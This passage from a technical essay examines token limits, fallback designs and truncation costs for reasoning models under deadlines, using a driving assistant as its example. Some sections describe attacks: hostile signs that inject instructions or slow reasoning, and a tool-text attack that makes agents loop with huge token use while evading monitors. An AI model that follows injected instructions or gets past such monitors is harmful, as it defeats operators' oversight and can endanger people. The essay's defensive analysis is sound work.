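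The short mode needs a hard limit as much as the long one does, because its output can still take too long for a deadline. On easy school arithmetic, the same model's short mode averaged 257 tokens, which would take the driving assistant 17.6 seconds. On hard competition problems, a smaller model's short mode averaged 4,124 tokens, which would take more than four and a half minutes at the same speed.

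ThinkSwitcher also chooses too early to help a request already running late. To use the short mode as a fallback, the system must start a new request at the switch, which leaves time for 15 tokens after the fixed overhead. Restarting discards 8 seconds of reasoning, which may be an advantage if the reasoning has gone wrong. The new request still contains the same image, so a hostile sign can affect it too. The operator could run a short-mode copy on another processor from the beginning and give it far more tokens, but would have to pay for a second copy of the large model.

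Another approach is to train the model to reason more briefly on every request. *LAPO* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this in two stages. In the first, the model attempted each problem several times, and a correct solution earned an extra reward if its length fell between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the correct solutions' lengths. This bonus shrank outside that range and reached zero 100 tokens beyond it.

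In the second stage, the model's reasoning began with a statement that it would answer in *n* tokens, where *n* came from the typical length of its own correct solutions. The extra reward was

exp(−(*L* − *n*)²/2σ²),

where *L* is the actual length and σ determines how quickly the reward falls as *L* moves away from *n*. Again, only correct solutions earned it. If the model later found shorter correct solutions to a problem, *n* decreased. The aim was for the model to learn how much reasoning a problem needs, so that a user would no longer have to specify it.

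In tests on mathematics problems, LAPO reduced token use by up to 40.9% and raised accuracy by 2.3%. If a driving model could save as much, a 177-token reply would shrink to about 105 tokens and fit within the assistant's budget of 111. But Wu and colleagues trained small models on mathematics, and the training does not impose a maximum length. The method may also help least with confusing or hostile inputs, where a defence needs it most, because they may resemble problems the model had not yet solved. For those problems, training set *n* to 4,096, the longest length allowed, to encourage the model to explore.

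Stating a budget in the prompt is even weaker. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a test in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the budgets in its prompt and reasoned only slightly longer when the budget was larger. Soft limits such as LAPO and the short mode are most useful before the switch to a fallback, where they make fallbacks rarer.

### A smaller model with a fixed list of actions

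A smaller model usually generates tokens faster, but it receives the same image as the large one. Han and colleagues, who slowed three different models with the same texts, suggest that models with limited reasoning ability may resist such attacks because these models stop earlier, but did not test this. Liang and colleagues found that the smallest of their three models wrote the longest answers. In the long mode, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 8,687 tokens per question and the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 7,098. These results are a further reason to give the small model its own hard limit.

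A model that chooses from a fixed list of actions can be limited to one output token. The developer gives each action a one-token code, and the decoding software sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity so that only those codes can be chosen. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* used the same technique to force the end of a trace. The software requests only one token, so generation cannot continue past it. If a small model takes 0.2 seconds to process the image and 0.01 seconds to generate a token, it returns an action in 0.21 seconds. The input still needs a size limit, because a larger input would take longer to process.

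The restriction guarantees a valid action but not a good one. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on a similar choice. Each model read a description of something unusual that a simulated air taxi had encountered, such as a fighter jet or a plane on a known flight path, and had to decide whether the aircraft should continue or fall back to a safer plan.

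| Model and method | Dangerous cases where it fell back | Harmless cases where it fell back | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B), one token | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, one token | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-4, one token | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 89% | 10% | 90% |

The small Llama model did little better than chance. These are old models, and current small models would probably do much better. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which one to choose. GPT-4 with one token was more accurate than GPT-3.5, yet it let the aircraft continue in 35% of the dangerous cases, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5. If falling back is safe and causes little disruption, GPT-3.5 is the better choice despite its many unnecessary interventions. GPT-4 with written reasoning was best overall, but it took almost 19 seconds on average in the team's timing tests, so it would miss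 the driving assistant's deadline.

A small model can also avoid generating text. Sinha and colleagues built a fast anomaly detector from an embedding model, which turns a description of the scene into a fixed-length list of numbers. The detector compares this list with those for scenes the robot has handled safely before, and reports an anomaly if even the most similar ones are too different. The embedding step took 0.028 seconds on a computer small enough for a drone, and an attacker can't make its output longer.

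The detector can flag an unusual scene, which would make it useful as an early warning for the driving assistant, but something else would have to choose between braking and changing lanes. Its accuracy also depends on the software that describes the scene. In simulated driving, the best language-based version reached about 95% when the researchers supplied correct lists of objects, but at most 70% with the raw output of an object detector.

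### A simple controller that can take over

All the options so far rely on a neural network that reads the scene. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses a much simpler program as the final fallback. An advanced controller, too complex to verify, runs the system in normal conditions. Engineers have verified a second, basic controller under stated assumptions. A third component monitors the state of the system and switches to the basic controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Runtime assurance is the general name for designs that monitor an unverified component in operation and override it when necessary.

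The rule for the driving assistant could be to brake when the distance to the obstruction, *d*, satisfies

*d* ≤ *v*²/(2*B*) + *v*Δ + *m*.

Here *v* is the car's speed, *B* its braking rate, Δ the delay before the brakes respond (including the time until the next check), and *m* a safety margin. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a margin of 2 metres, the right-hand side is about 21 metres. The car reaches that distance after about 9.7 seconds if nothing changes. The controller needs only the speed and the distance, which it can get from radar, so readable text in the scene does not affect it.

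This rule depends on the state of the car, whereas a latency budget depends only on the clock. If another car pulls in 20 metres ahead after one second and stops, the controller brakes immediately, even though the assistant still has 7 seconds left before the switch. The system should keep both rules and act on whichever applies first.

The controller's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 32 metres to stop, and a controller designed for 6 will brake too late. Radar may also miss an object. Even if braking works perfectly, the car could stop on a railway crossing, because the controller doesn't take into account where the car will come to rest and verification covers only the car's motion.

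### Keeping an escape route open while the model reasons

A basic controller is useless if the vehicle can no longer carry out the safe manoeuvre by the time the model answers. Sinha and colleagues designed a robot system called AESOP (unrelated to the attack on pipelines of the same name described earlier) to prevent this. It uses model predictive control, which plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

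At every step, the robot computes several recovery plans and a plan for its normal task. Each recovery plan ends in a region where the robot can remain safe, such as an alternative landing site. The recovery plans are identical for the first *K* steps, where *K* is the longest the slow language model should take. They also share their first step with the normal plan.

When the fast detector reports an anomaly, the system queries the language model to determine which recovery plan to follow, if any. Meanwhile, the robot keeps all the available recovery plans possible, usually by slowing down. The plans diverge only after *K* steps, so the robot can continue until then without the model's answer. Once the model responds, the robot follows the chosen plan or returns to its normal task.

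Sinha and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 500 simulated drone flights. In every flight, their planner reached the recovery region that the language model chose. A planner that prepared for recovery but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that started planning only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. All three had to carry out the model's choice, so the difference came from whether that choice was still possible when it arrived.

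The same idea gives the driving assistant more time. If the car starts to slow down gently as soon as the camera captures the obstruction, at 2 metres per second squared until it reaches 30 kilometres an hour, full braking can wait until about 17 seconds after the image. The extra 7 seconds allow about 106 more tokens, which nearly doubles the token budget. However, the car also slows down for harmless obstructions.

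A mathematical proof supports the method, but it assumes that the robot's model of its own motion is accurate and that the language model answers within *K*. For the experiments with a real drone, the researchers timed 500 ordinary queries, which took 3.1 seconds on average, and set *K* to 4.3 seconds because 95% of the queries finished within that time. They expected a strict output template to keep the answers to a stable length, but a template is a soft limit. No query in their flight tests exceeded *K*, but an attack that doubled the average time would raise it to 6.2 seconds, which is longer than *K*.

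Sinha and colleagues left the question of what to do after a timeout to future work. A default recovery plan would solve most of this problem. All the recovery plans are still possible just before *K* runs out, so the system can follow one that the operator chose in advance and ignore any later answer. The default may not be the best plan, but the robot will not be waiting for an answer when the plans diverge.

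### When stopping is dangerous

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the vehicle is, although many fallback designs treat it as the safe action. Suppose the driving assistant's fallback stops the car in a live motorway lane just after a bend. A driver behind it travelling at 110 kilometres an hour, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 124 metres to stop. If the bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 metres away, they will collide. It would be safer to slow down, switch on the hazard lights and pull onto the hard shoulder, if there is one and it is clear.

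The system should therefore choose its safe action in advance. An ordinary program can use the map and sensors to update the choice every second. For example, it can choose to stop on a quiet street, pull over on a motorway, or keep driving to the exit in a tunnel. The reserve only needs to cover the time to start the manoeuvre, but the vehicle must be able to complete it without the language model. Pulling over takes much longer than braking and needs working steering and sensors, so it can fail in more ways.

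An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback may be to hold altitude, follow a circular path or divert to another airport. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, a drone diverted to a second landing pad if another drone occupied the first, and hovered in a holding zone if both were occupied. Their proof requires recovery regions where the robot can stay indefinitely. A drone on the ground meets this requirement, but a hovering one does not, so it needs another fallback before its battery runs out.

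### Handing over to a person or declining

A person may recognise a hostile sign at once, but software can't guarantee how quickly they will respond. If the assistant calls for help at 8 seconds, the driver has 2 seconds to look up, understand the scene and act. That is too short to read the unfinished trace, whose 111 tokens are roughly 80 words and take about 20 seconds to read. The driver needs to see the obstruction, the action the car will take by default and the time remaining.

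A handover should therefore begin much earlier, for example when a monitor first reports a risk, and the car should carry out its default action if nobody responds. Remote operators have the same problem, plus network delay. If one operator supervises 20 vehicles and several of them use a road with a hostile sign, their requests may arrive together, and most will have to wait.

The system can also decline to answer. A chat service can use a prepared message to tell the user that the model could not finish, which takes almost no time and does not mislead anyone. The user can then ask a simpler question or wait for a slower service. Declining also works when the driving assistant only advises. But when the assistant is inside the control loop, a refusal leaves the car without a decision, so another part of the system must have a safe action ready.

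### Combining the options

The table compares the driving assistant's options after the switch at 8 seconds. The times exclude the margin for irregular delays. Only the controller's time includes the 0.05 seconds needed to pass on the result.

| Fallback | Longest running time | Information lost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 1.65 s, with a limit of 25 tokens | The rest of the reasoning | A guess looks like a considered decision |
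| Structured partial answer | Almost none | Fields not yet complete | No action written yet, or one that depends on a missing condition |
| Short mode of the same model | 1.65 s, with a limit of 15 tokens | All earlier reasoning | Too few tokens, and the same hostile input |
| Small model with action codes | 0.21 s if already loaded | Reasons and any action not on the list | Valid but wrong action |
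| Simple controller | 0.05 s to issue the command | The meaning of the scene | Wrong assumptions about the road, sensors or safe place to stop |
| Handover to a person | No fixed maximum | Whatever the person has no time to take in | No response in time |
| Declining | Almost none | The whole decision | Nothing else is ready to act |

An operator can use several fallbacks in sequence. For example, the system could close the trace at 8 seconds and allow 24 tokens for a forced answer. If the answer is missing or invalid, the controller still has just enough time to issue its command. The last fallback should not use the language model, its processor or a network connection, because a fault in any of these may be why the system needs it.

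### The argument against fallbacks, and the reply

*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Amazon's Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks. A fallback that rarely runs is hard to test, because tests seldom reproduce the overload or combination of faults that triggers it. It may contain an error that nobody notices for months or years. When the fallback finally runs, the system is already in trouble, and the fallback can add to the load.

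Gabrielson describes an outage at Amazon in about 2001. The company's website had begun to show delivery times for every product. The web servers got these from caches, because the main database could not handle so many requests. If a cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up and brought down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped working worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see delivery times.

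The operator of a fleet of cars could repeat this mistake. Suppose each car calls a small model on a shared server when its own model runs late, and the operator has sized the server to handle 1% of requests. If a software update slows the main model in every car, all the cars will call the server at the same time and overload it. Tests on a single car would not have revealed this problem. A simple controller in each car avoids it because the controller shares no resources with the rest of the fleet.

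Amazon's preferred alternatives do not all suit a system with a deadline. One is to make the main process more reliable, which is always worthwhile but cannot guarantee that a language model will finish. Another is to let the caller handle the error, often by retrying, but a car 10 seconds from an obstruction has no time for a series of retries. Gabrielson also asks why anyone would keep the main process if the fallback is more reliable. A car needs its main process because a controller that can only brake, though dependable, would leave the car stuck behind every obstruction it could have driven around.

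The best reply to the objection comes from Amazon itself, which recommends running the main process and the alternative continuously and treating both as valid sources of answers. A service might choose between their answers at random, so that a fault in either soon becomes visible. Amazon no longer calls the second process a fallback in this arrangement, since it is part of normal operation. According to *System Switch* (2026), real-time agents often have a similar arrangement, in which a fast component acts while a slow one runs continuously beside it. A driving assistant could follow this pattern by having its model only advise a simple controller, which always drives the car. If the model ran late, the controller would keep driving without a new suggestion, so there would be no switch to an untested process.

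Choosing at random is not acceptable if one answer may be much worse than the other. The system can instead run the small model on every request, only recording its answers and comparing them with the large model's. This shows whether the small model still works and how often the two disagree, but it does not test the switch between models.

The operator can test the switch by triggering it on a schedule in places where the fallback action is harmless, such as a closed yard or an empty car park. If the fallback fails with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier attempts, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is about 5%, so 3,000 tests without a failure are fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% in the conditions tested. A fleet that handles 100,000 requests a day and triggers the fallback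 on one in every thousand would need 30 days to run that many tests, and would have to start again after any significant change to the model, software or hardware.

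## What truncation costs when safety depends on the answer

Even a fallback that works every time replaces the rest of the model's output, and the harm depends on what is missing. Losing an explanation does the least harm. Once the driving assistant has instructed the car to slow down, the car can do so without the reason, though an engineer who later investigates the decision might need it.

Truncation is more serious when it removes a warning, and warnings often come at the end of an answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take. The full answer is two 500-milligram tablets every four to six hours, with no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. If the token limit cuts the answer off after "six hours", the text still looks complete, but a person who took two tablets every four hours would take 12 in a day.

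A half-written command can be dangerous because it may still be valid. In SQL, a language for working with databases, `DELETE FROM orders WHERE year < 2015` removes old orders. If the command is cut off before `WHERE`, it removes every order. A half-written plan can do similar damage in the physical world. If a robot arm has to lift a pan of hot oil, carry it to a counter and put it down, a plan that lacks the last step leaves the arm holding the pan in the air.

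The hardest loss to notice is a wrong decision based on unfinished reasoning. The decision is complete and well-formed, so no format check will catch the error. Most research on early stopping measures this kind of loss.

### Safeguards in the design of the answer

The part whose absence would do the most harm should come first, as in a structured partial answer. Output for a robot should give the action before the explanation, and the answer to the paracetamol question should give the daily maximum before the dose. A condition should be in the same field as the action it restricts, so that the software receives both or neither.

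The order of the parts does not protect a command or a plan from truncation, because every part is necessary. Software should therefore act only on complete and valid outputs. Besides the usual checks for truncation, it can compare the number of steps with a count at the top of the plan. The robot then cannot begin the first step until the model has written the last. The developer can reduce this delay by dividing a long plan into short blocks that each end in a state where the robot can safely wait.

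When a truncated answer goes to a person, the service should mark it as incomplete and warn that it may lack important conditions. Many chat services display text as the model generates it, so the user may read a dose before the limit cuts off the rest of the answer. For medical questions, a service could hold the text back until a whole section is ready, although the user would wait longer to see it. Programs that store the text should keep the mark with it, or another model may later summarise the partial answer as if it were complete.

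A forced answer needs to be marked as forced, because it looks finished but can be much less reliable. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The model finished 37.4% of the problems and got 99.0% of those right. For the rest, a program searched the truncated text for an answer, taking the last number if it found nothing better, and was right 31.8% of the time.

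In 1,000 such problems, the model would finish about 374 and get four of them wrong. Rejecting the other 626 outputs, which were truncated, would lose about 199 correct answers but avoid 427 outputs with a wrong answer or none. That is worthwhile if the fallback is safe. The problems that the model finished were probably easier, so finishing early doesn't prove that an answer is right.

An early stop can also weaken the explanation behind a correct answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for stopping early. For some of them, a separate language model scored how well the remaining reasoning supported the answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. On correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, three methods scored about 10 to 32 points below full reasoning. An automated judge can be wrong,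 and some answers with full reasoning had the same gaps. Still, a person who relies on the reasoning to check a decision may find the crucial step missing.

### How accuracy changes when reasoning stops early

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) had several open models solve mathematics and programming problems in full, then cut off each reasoning trace at points between 10% and 90% of its length. In one version they only closed the trace, and in another they also forced the model to begin its answer in the required format. With few exceptions, accuracy rose gradually the later they cut the trace, so even unfinished reasoning was usually useful.

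However, on harder problems, interrupting the reasoning early made the final answer up to ten times longer than after full reasoning, because the model continued to reason inside the answer. In programming tasks, it often did this in code comments. The driving assistant's 25-token limit on a forced answer would stop this extra reasoning, but perhaps before the model reached a decision.

Nguyen and colleagues found that this behaviour depends heavily on the model. After early stops, they saw signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of the answers from Qwen3.5-4B but in almost none from gpt-oss-20b. The rates are approximate because they mostly looked for words such as "wait" and "actually", which can also appear in an ordinary answer. The difference is large enough that operators should repeat the test on the model they will use.

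Asking a model to hurry can do more harm than forcing it to stop. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues also inserted an instruction to answer faster partway through the reasoning. Accuracy fell only slightly on easier tasks, but on competition mathematics and harder programming problems, some models stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Developers who plan to warn a model that its time is running out should therefore test whether the warning causes errors.

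Interrupting a trace at a percentage of its length is useful for research, but an operator has to set a limit in tokens. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of seven reasoning models at fixed token budgets on five sets of multiple-choice questions. If a model finished within the budget, they kept its answer. Otherwise, they gave the unfinished trace back to the model and forced it to choose an answer. The table shows the average results at a budget of 1,500 tokens.

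| Questions | Full reasoning | Budget of 1,500 tokens | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 88.3% | 72.9% | 15.4 |
| SuperGPQA (many graduate subjects) | 66.3% | 59.7% | 6.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 86.1% | 84.3% | 1.8 |
| MedXpertQA (expert medicine) | 48.9% | 47.5% | 1.4 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 95.1% | 94.1% | 1.0 |

Across all five sets, accuracy was 65.5% with 500 tokens, 71.7% with 1,500, 75.0% with 4,000 and 76.8% with 16,000, compared with 76.9% for full reasoning. Raising the limit from 500 to 4,000 tokens added 9.5 points, while raising it from 4,000 to 16,000 added only 1.8. These averages include answers that the models finished in time. On 6,500 attempts that the 1,500-token limit cut off, the forced answers were right only 56.4% of the time.

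Part of that loss comes from the fallback rather than the limit. The researchers also gave the end of each unfinished trace to Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options in one step without generating text. On the same 6,500 attempts, Jev answered correctly about 65% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, using Jev reduced the loss from 15.4 points to 6.3. A separate decision model is therefore an attractive fallback when the system has a fixed list of actions. But Jev also did well on many questions without seeing any reasoning, and it may be much less accurate on unusual road scenes than on exam questions.

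Training can also reduce the accuracy lost to truncation. *Settle* (2026) describes models trained to stop reasoning once further work is unlikely to help. With a cap of 2,560 tokens, an ordinary model averaged 2,314 tokens and was right 80.77% of the time, while a version that had learned when to stop averaged 2,356 tokens and was right 93.71% of the time. Average use was nearly the same, but a cap cuts tokens from the questions that need the longest reasoning. This strengthens the case for using a soft limit alongside the hard one.

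### When unfinished reasoning is worse than none

Under a very tight token limit, a model may do better without a reasoning trace. In the arithmetic test by Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% with reasoning on and 93.1% with it off, both under a 512-token limit. The reasoning mode caught up only when the limit was raised to 2,048 tokens.

They explain the result with a simple formula. Let *F* be the share of problems that the model finishes within the limit, *a* its accuracy on those, and *u* its accuracy on the unfinished ones. Then

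accuracy = *Fa* + (1 − *F*)*u*.

At 512 tokens, this gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%. The formula always holds for the data it comes from, so it is useful for showing an operator what to measure. It also explains why a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse. That model wrote longer traces and finished only 0.7% of them within 512 tokens, so it scored 18.4% with reasoning, compared with 95.5% without.

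This seems to conflict with the multiple-choice results, where 500 tokens of unfinished reasoning raised average accuracy from 53.4% to 65.5%. The results probably differ because the experiments used different baselines for answering without reasoning. Qwen3-8B still wrote 152 tokens on average with its reasoning mode off, enough to work through a school problem in the answer itself. In the multiple-choice baseline, the models had to choose an option without showing any working. The multiple-choice tests also used a separate request for the answer, so a long trace could not use up the answer's tokens.

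Cutting reasoning short can make a model less accurate than not reasoning at all, even when software chooses when to stop. On two sets of factual questions, Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B was right 56.9% of the time with full reasoning, 52.4% with none, and 46.5% with a stopping method called DEER. An operator who has to set a low limit should therefore compare truncated reasoning with no reasoning on the real task before choosing either.

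### When a limit costs nothing

Extra reasoning can also make an answer worse. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in many experiments, accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines. A limit near the peak would save time without reducing accuracy.

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average, but this does not prove that length causes errors. The paper mentions one possible reason, that a model that starts on the wrong path may write a long trace as it tries to recover. Cutting off such an attempt would not make it correct.

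In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing different points in the same trace. They stopped models that reason about images after every line of a trace and forced an answer. In many cases, the model could give the right answer early on but later changed it to a wrong one, often because it misread the image or made a logical error. Stopping at the first correct point would have raised accuracy by up to 21%.

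No real system can achieve that gain, because it would have to know the right answer to recognise the point. The method also gives a model many chances to guess. With four options, ten independent random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that the effect was larger on questions without fixed options, where lucky guesses are rarer. Models lost a correct answer on 24% of those questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. The reply is reasonable, but the comparison does not show how much of the effect was luck.

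Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the harm done by extra reasoning from chance variation. They picked random points in each trace, generated eight answers at each point, and compared the drops in accuracy from earlier to later points with those that chance alone would produce. The drops were larger than chance would explain by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3.55 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that extra reasoning can reduce accuracy and that its average effect is much smaller than 21%.

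The effect may matter more for models that developers have compressed to fit on a small computer, such as a robot's. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The uncompressed model improved from 74.2% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 90.0% with 16,000. For a heavily compressed model, however, a limit can raise accuracy. One such version scored 41.4% when the software forced an answer after 16,000 tokens, but only 27.8% when it could run to 32,000 without a forced answer. Another, which was forced to answer both times, fell from 33.6% at 1,000 tokens to 28.8% at 16,000.

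Software generally cannot yet tell which reasoning traces will get worse. Caldarella and colleagues found that common early-stopping methods removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but did not prevent the harmful kind. In an audit by Nguyen and colleagues, most methods failed mainly by stopping before the model had a reliable answer. Operators should expect a limit to cause some loss of accuracy until tests on the system's own task show otherwise.

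### Less reasoning and resistance to manipulation

A short limit might also make a model easier to manipulate. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (January 2025) reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that giving OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning reduced the success rate of many kinds of attack, often towards zero, but there were important exceptions.

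Later that year, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the claim on 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. In one test, the model had to ignore an unrelated instruction in the text it was processing. QwQ-32B did so about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. In another, attackers tried to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions, and its resistance rose from about 60% to 80%.

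The researchers think longer reasoning helped because the developer's prompt explicitly told the model not to follow other instructions, and the model had more room to notice and apply this rule. Longer reasoning did not clearly help against direct requests for harmful content, where Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of requests at every budget. A limit on reasoning therefore seems most likely to weaken defences that depend on the model working out which instructions to obey.

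The driving assistant is in this position because it must decide whether text in the scene is an instruction. Its budget of 111 tokens is close to the lowest in these tests. The tests used text rather than camera images, so the percentages do not carry over, but the risk is plausible. A sign could contain an instruction and also lengthen the reasoning, so that the limit stops the model before it rejects the instruction. A fixed list of actions restricts what such an instruction can achieve, but it does not help if the attacker wants a permitted action, such as "continue".

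The relationship reverses when an attacker can see the reasoning, because a longer trace has more chances to reveal something forbidden. Wu, Xiang and colleagues checked whether the trace contained the forbidden text, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, a 14-billion-parameter model resisted injected instructions about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning but less than 20% with 16,000. If each token has a chance *r* of revealing something forbidden, the chance that a trace of *n* tokens does so is at least 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which grows with *n*. Forbidden text in a trace is not always harmful. But if the model can call tools while it reasons, a bad step may take effect before the final answer, and a shorter trace leaves fewer chances for that.

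### Evidence from medicine, robotics and driving

The losses of 1.0 and 1.4 points on medical questions are reassuring only about exam performance. The models chose from written options, so they could not leave out a maximum dose, and no patient acted on their answers. On MedXpertQA, the models were wrong about half the time even with full reasoning, which would be a much bigger problem in a hospital than the effect of the limit.

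The air-taxi test in the previous section is closer to a safety decision, but it compared written reasoning with one-token answers, so it does not show what happens when a limit cuts reasoning off partway. In driving, Han and colleagues measured how much a sign delays a model, and SlowTrack measured crashes caused by delay.

None of these studies measured the harm that a truncated answer does in a vehicle, a robot or a clinic. An operator can collect some of the missing evidence by running the model on recorded scenes, stopping it at the planned limit, and letting the resulting decision control a simulated vehicle. Repeating the runs with the simulation paused until the model finishes its answer shows how many of the accidents come from truncation.

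### How common attacks must be for a limit to pay

An operator can weigh these losses against the harm from late answers. Let *p* be the share of ordinary requests that the limit cuts off, *h* the chance that a cut does harm, and *c* the cost of that harm. If attacks are rare, the limit costs about *phc* per request. Let *q* be the share of requests under attack, *m* the chance that an attack makes the answer late when there is no limit, and *L* the cost of a late answer. If the limit prevents every such delay, it saves *qmL* per request. It pays when

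*q* > *phc* / (*mL*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the limit cuts off 1% of ordinary requests, as a budget at the 99th percentile would, and that one cut in five does harm. Suppose also that every attack makes the answer late, and that a late answer is 100 times as bad as a harmful cut. Then *p* = 0.01, *h* = 0.2, *c* = 1, *m* = 1 and *L* = 100, and the threshold is 0.00002, or one attack in 50,000 requests. If a harmful cut is as bad as a late answer, as it might be when the answer loses a vital warning, *c* is 100 and the threshold rises to one attack in 500 requests.

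Whether truncation is reasonable depends on the system. There is a stronger case for it in a car that would hit an obstruction while waiting for the model, especially if the car loses only an explanation. A service that answers medical questions for people at home has more reason to let the model finish, because a reply that arrives a minute late seldom injures anyone.

The calculation leaves out the harm that the fallback may do after an attack. If stopping in traffic causes a loss of 50, the limit prevents a loss of only 50 per attack, and the first threshold doubles to one in 25,000. The calculation also leaves out ordinary requests that would have been late even without an attack. When the limit cuts off one of those, the loss is smaller than *c*, since the full answer would have come too late to use. *h* is the hardest value to estimate, and an operator who is unsure of it should try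 a low and a high figure. If the decision changes between them, reviewing a sample of truncated answers by hand would be more useful than refining the other numbers.

### Who bears the cost

Truncation mostly harms legitimate requests that are long or hard. Gu and colleagues warn that limits on a system's work can reduce both usefulness and fairness, and an average truncation rate can hide the unfairness. Suppose 10% of requests are hard and account for 90% of the truncated answers. If the limit cuts off 1% of all requests, it cuts off 9% of the hard ones and about 0.1% of the others.

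Those hard requests may also be the ones where an answer matters most. Suppose a harmful cut does 10 units of harm on a hard request and 1 on any other. The average harm over the requests that the limit cuts off is 9.1, which puts the correct threshold at about one attack in 5,500. Averaging over all requests instead gives 1.9 and a threshold of about one in 26,000, so an operator who uses that average will set a limit that looks justified when it is not.

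No single limit suits every question. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that extra reasoning starts to do harm after about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones. A 2,000-token limit would cut off useful reasoning on hard problems, while an 8,000-token limit could let easy ones run far past the point where reasoning helps.

However, the people who lose most are those whose questions the model can answer, but only slowly, so difficulty alone does not predict the loss. The medical questions in MedXpertQA were the hardest of the five multiple-choice sets, yet the limit of 1,500 tokens lowered scores by only 1.4 points on them, compared with 15.4 on GPQA-Diamond. The models could solve most of the GPQA questions given enough time, but more time did not help on many of the medical ones. An operator can find the requests that need more time by rerunning a sample of truncated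 requests with a much higher limit and checking which answers improve.

### Strict and loose limits

A strict limit makes sense when late answers are very harmful, attacks are fairly common and the fallback is good. In the multiple-choice tests, the models reached 93% of their full accuracy with a budget of 1,500 tokens, so a strict limit need not make the service unusable for most users. It also leaves more time for a better fallback, such as a second model or a person, and reduces the operator's bill for each attack.

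The case for a loose limit is strongest when nobody has to act by a fixed deadline. Truncation then hurts users with hard questions and saves only some time and money. Such a service can keep the limit loose and let users choose between a quick answer and a slow one. A loose limit also avoids the tighter budgets at which models are easiest to manipulate and unfinished reasoning can be worse than none.

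For a system with a deadline, the best starting point is the loosest token limit that still leaves the full time reserved for the fallback under heavy load. If a limit of 111 tokens does this, lowering it to 60 cuts off more answers without making any more of them punctual. Raising it to 300 cuts off fewer, but an attack can then push the answer past the deadline. An operator who wants a lower limit needs another reason, such as cost or a fallback that needs more time, and should check that the gain is worth the extra truncated answers.

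## Budgets for agents and for shared servers

A token limit that suits a single answer can fail badly for an agent, which calls a model many times to complete one task. If each call can generate up to *M* tokens and a run takes *n* calls, the run can generate up to *nM* tokens, and the limit on each call does not restrict *n*.

### Why a limit on each call does not limit the run

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, considered an attacker who controls one of an agent's tools. They changed only text that the agent reads from the tool, and left the tool's functions and final result unchanged. The changed text led the agent to call the tool repeatedly and write very long requests to it, but the agent still completed most tasks correctly.

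The researchers tested six models on two sets of tool-use tasks, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per call. On one set, Mistral Large normally generated 87 tokens per task, but under attack it generated 57,255, or 658 times as many. That factor is so high partly because the normal figure is so low. On the other set, Seed-32B went from 1,298 tokens to 85,037, a larger total but only 66 times the normal amount. Both totals under attack exceed the limit for a single call. When the researchers used the OverThink attack in a single turn, no model averaged much more than 13,000 tokens.

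Checking the final answers would have missed most of this, because Llama-3.3-70B still completed 96.2% of one set of tasks under attack, compared with 98.1% normally. Monitors that checked the model's output or the whole run for suspicious behaviour flagged less than 3% of the attacked runs. The attack also increased energy use by 100 to 560 times and roughly halved the speed of ordinary work on the same machines.

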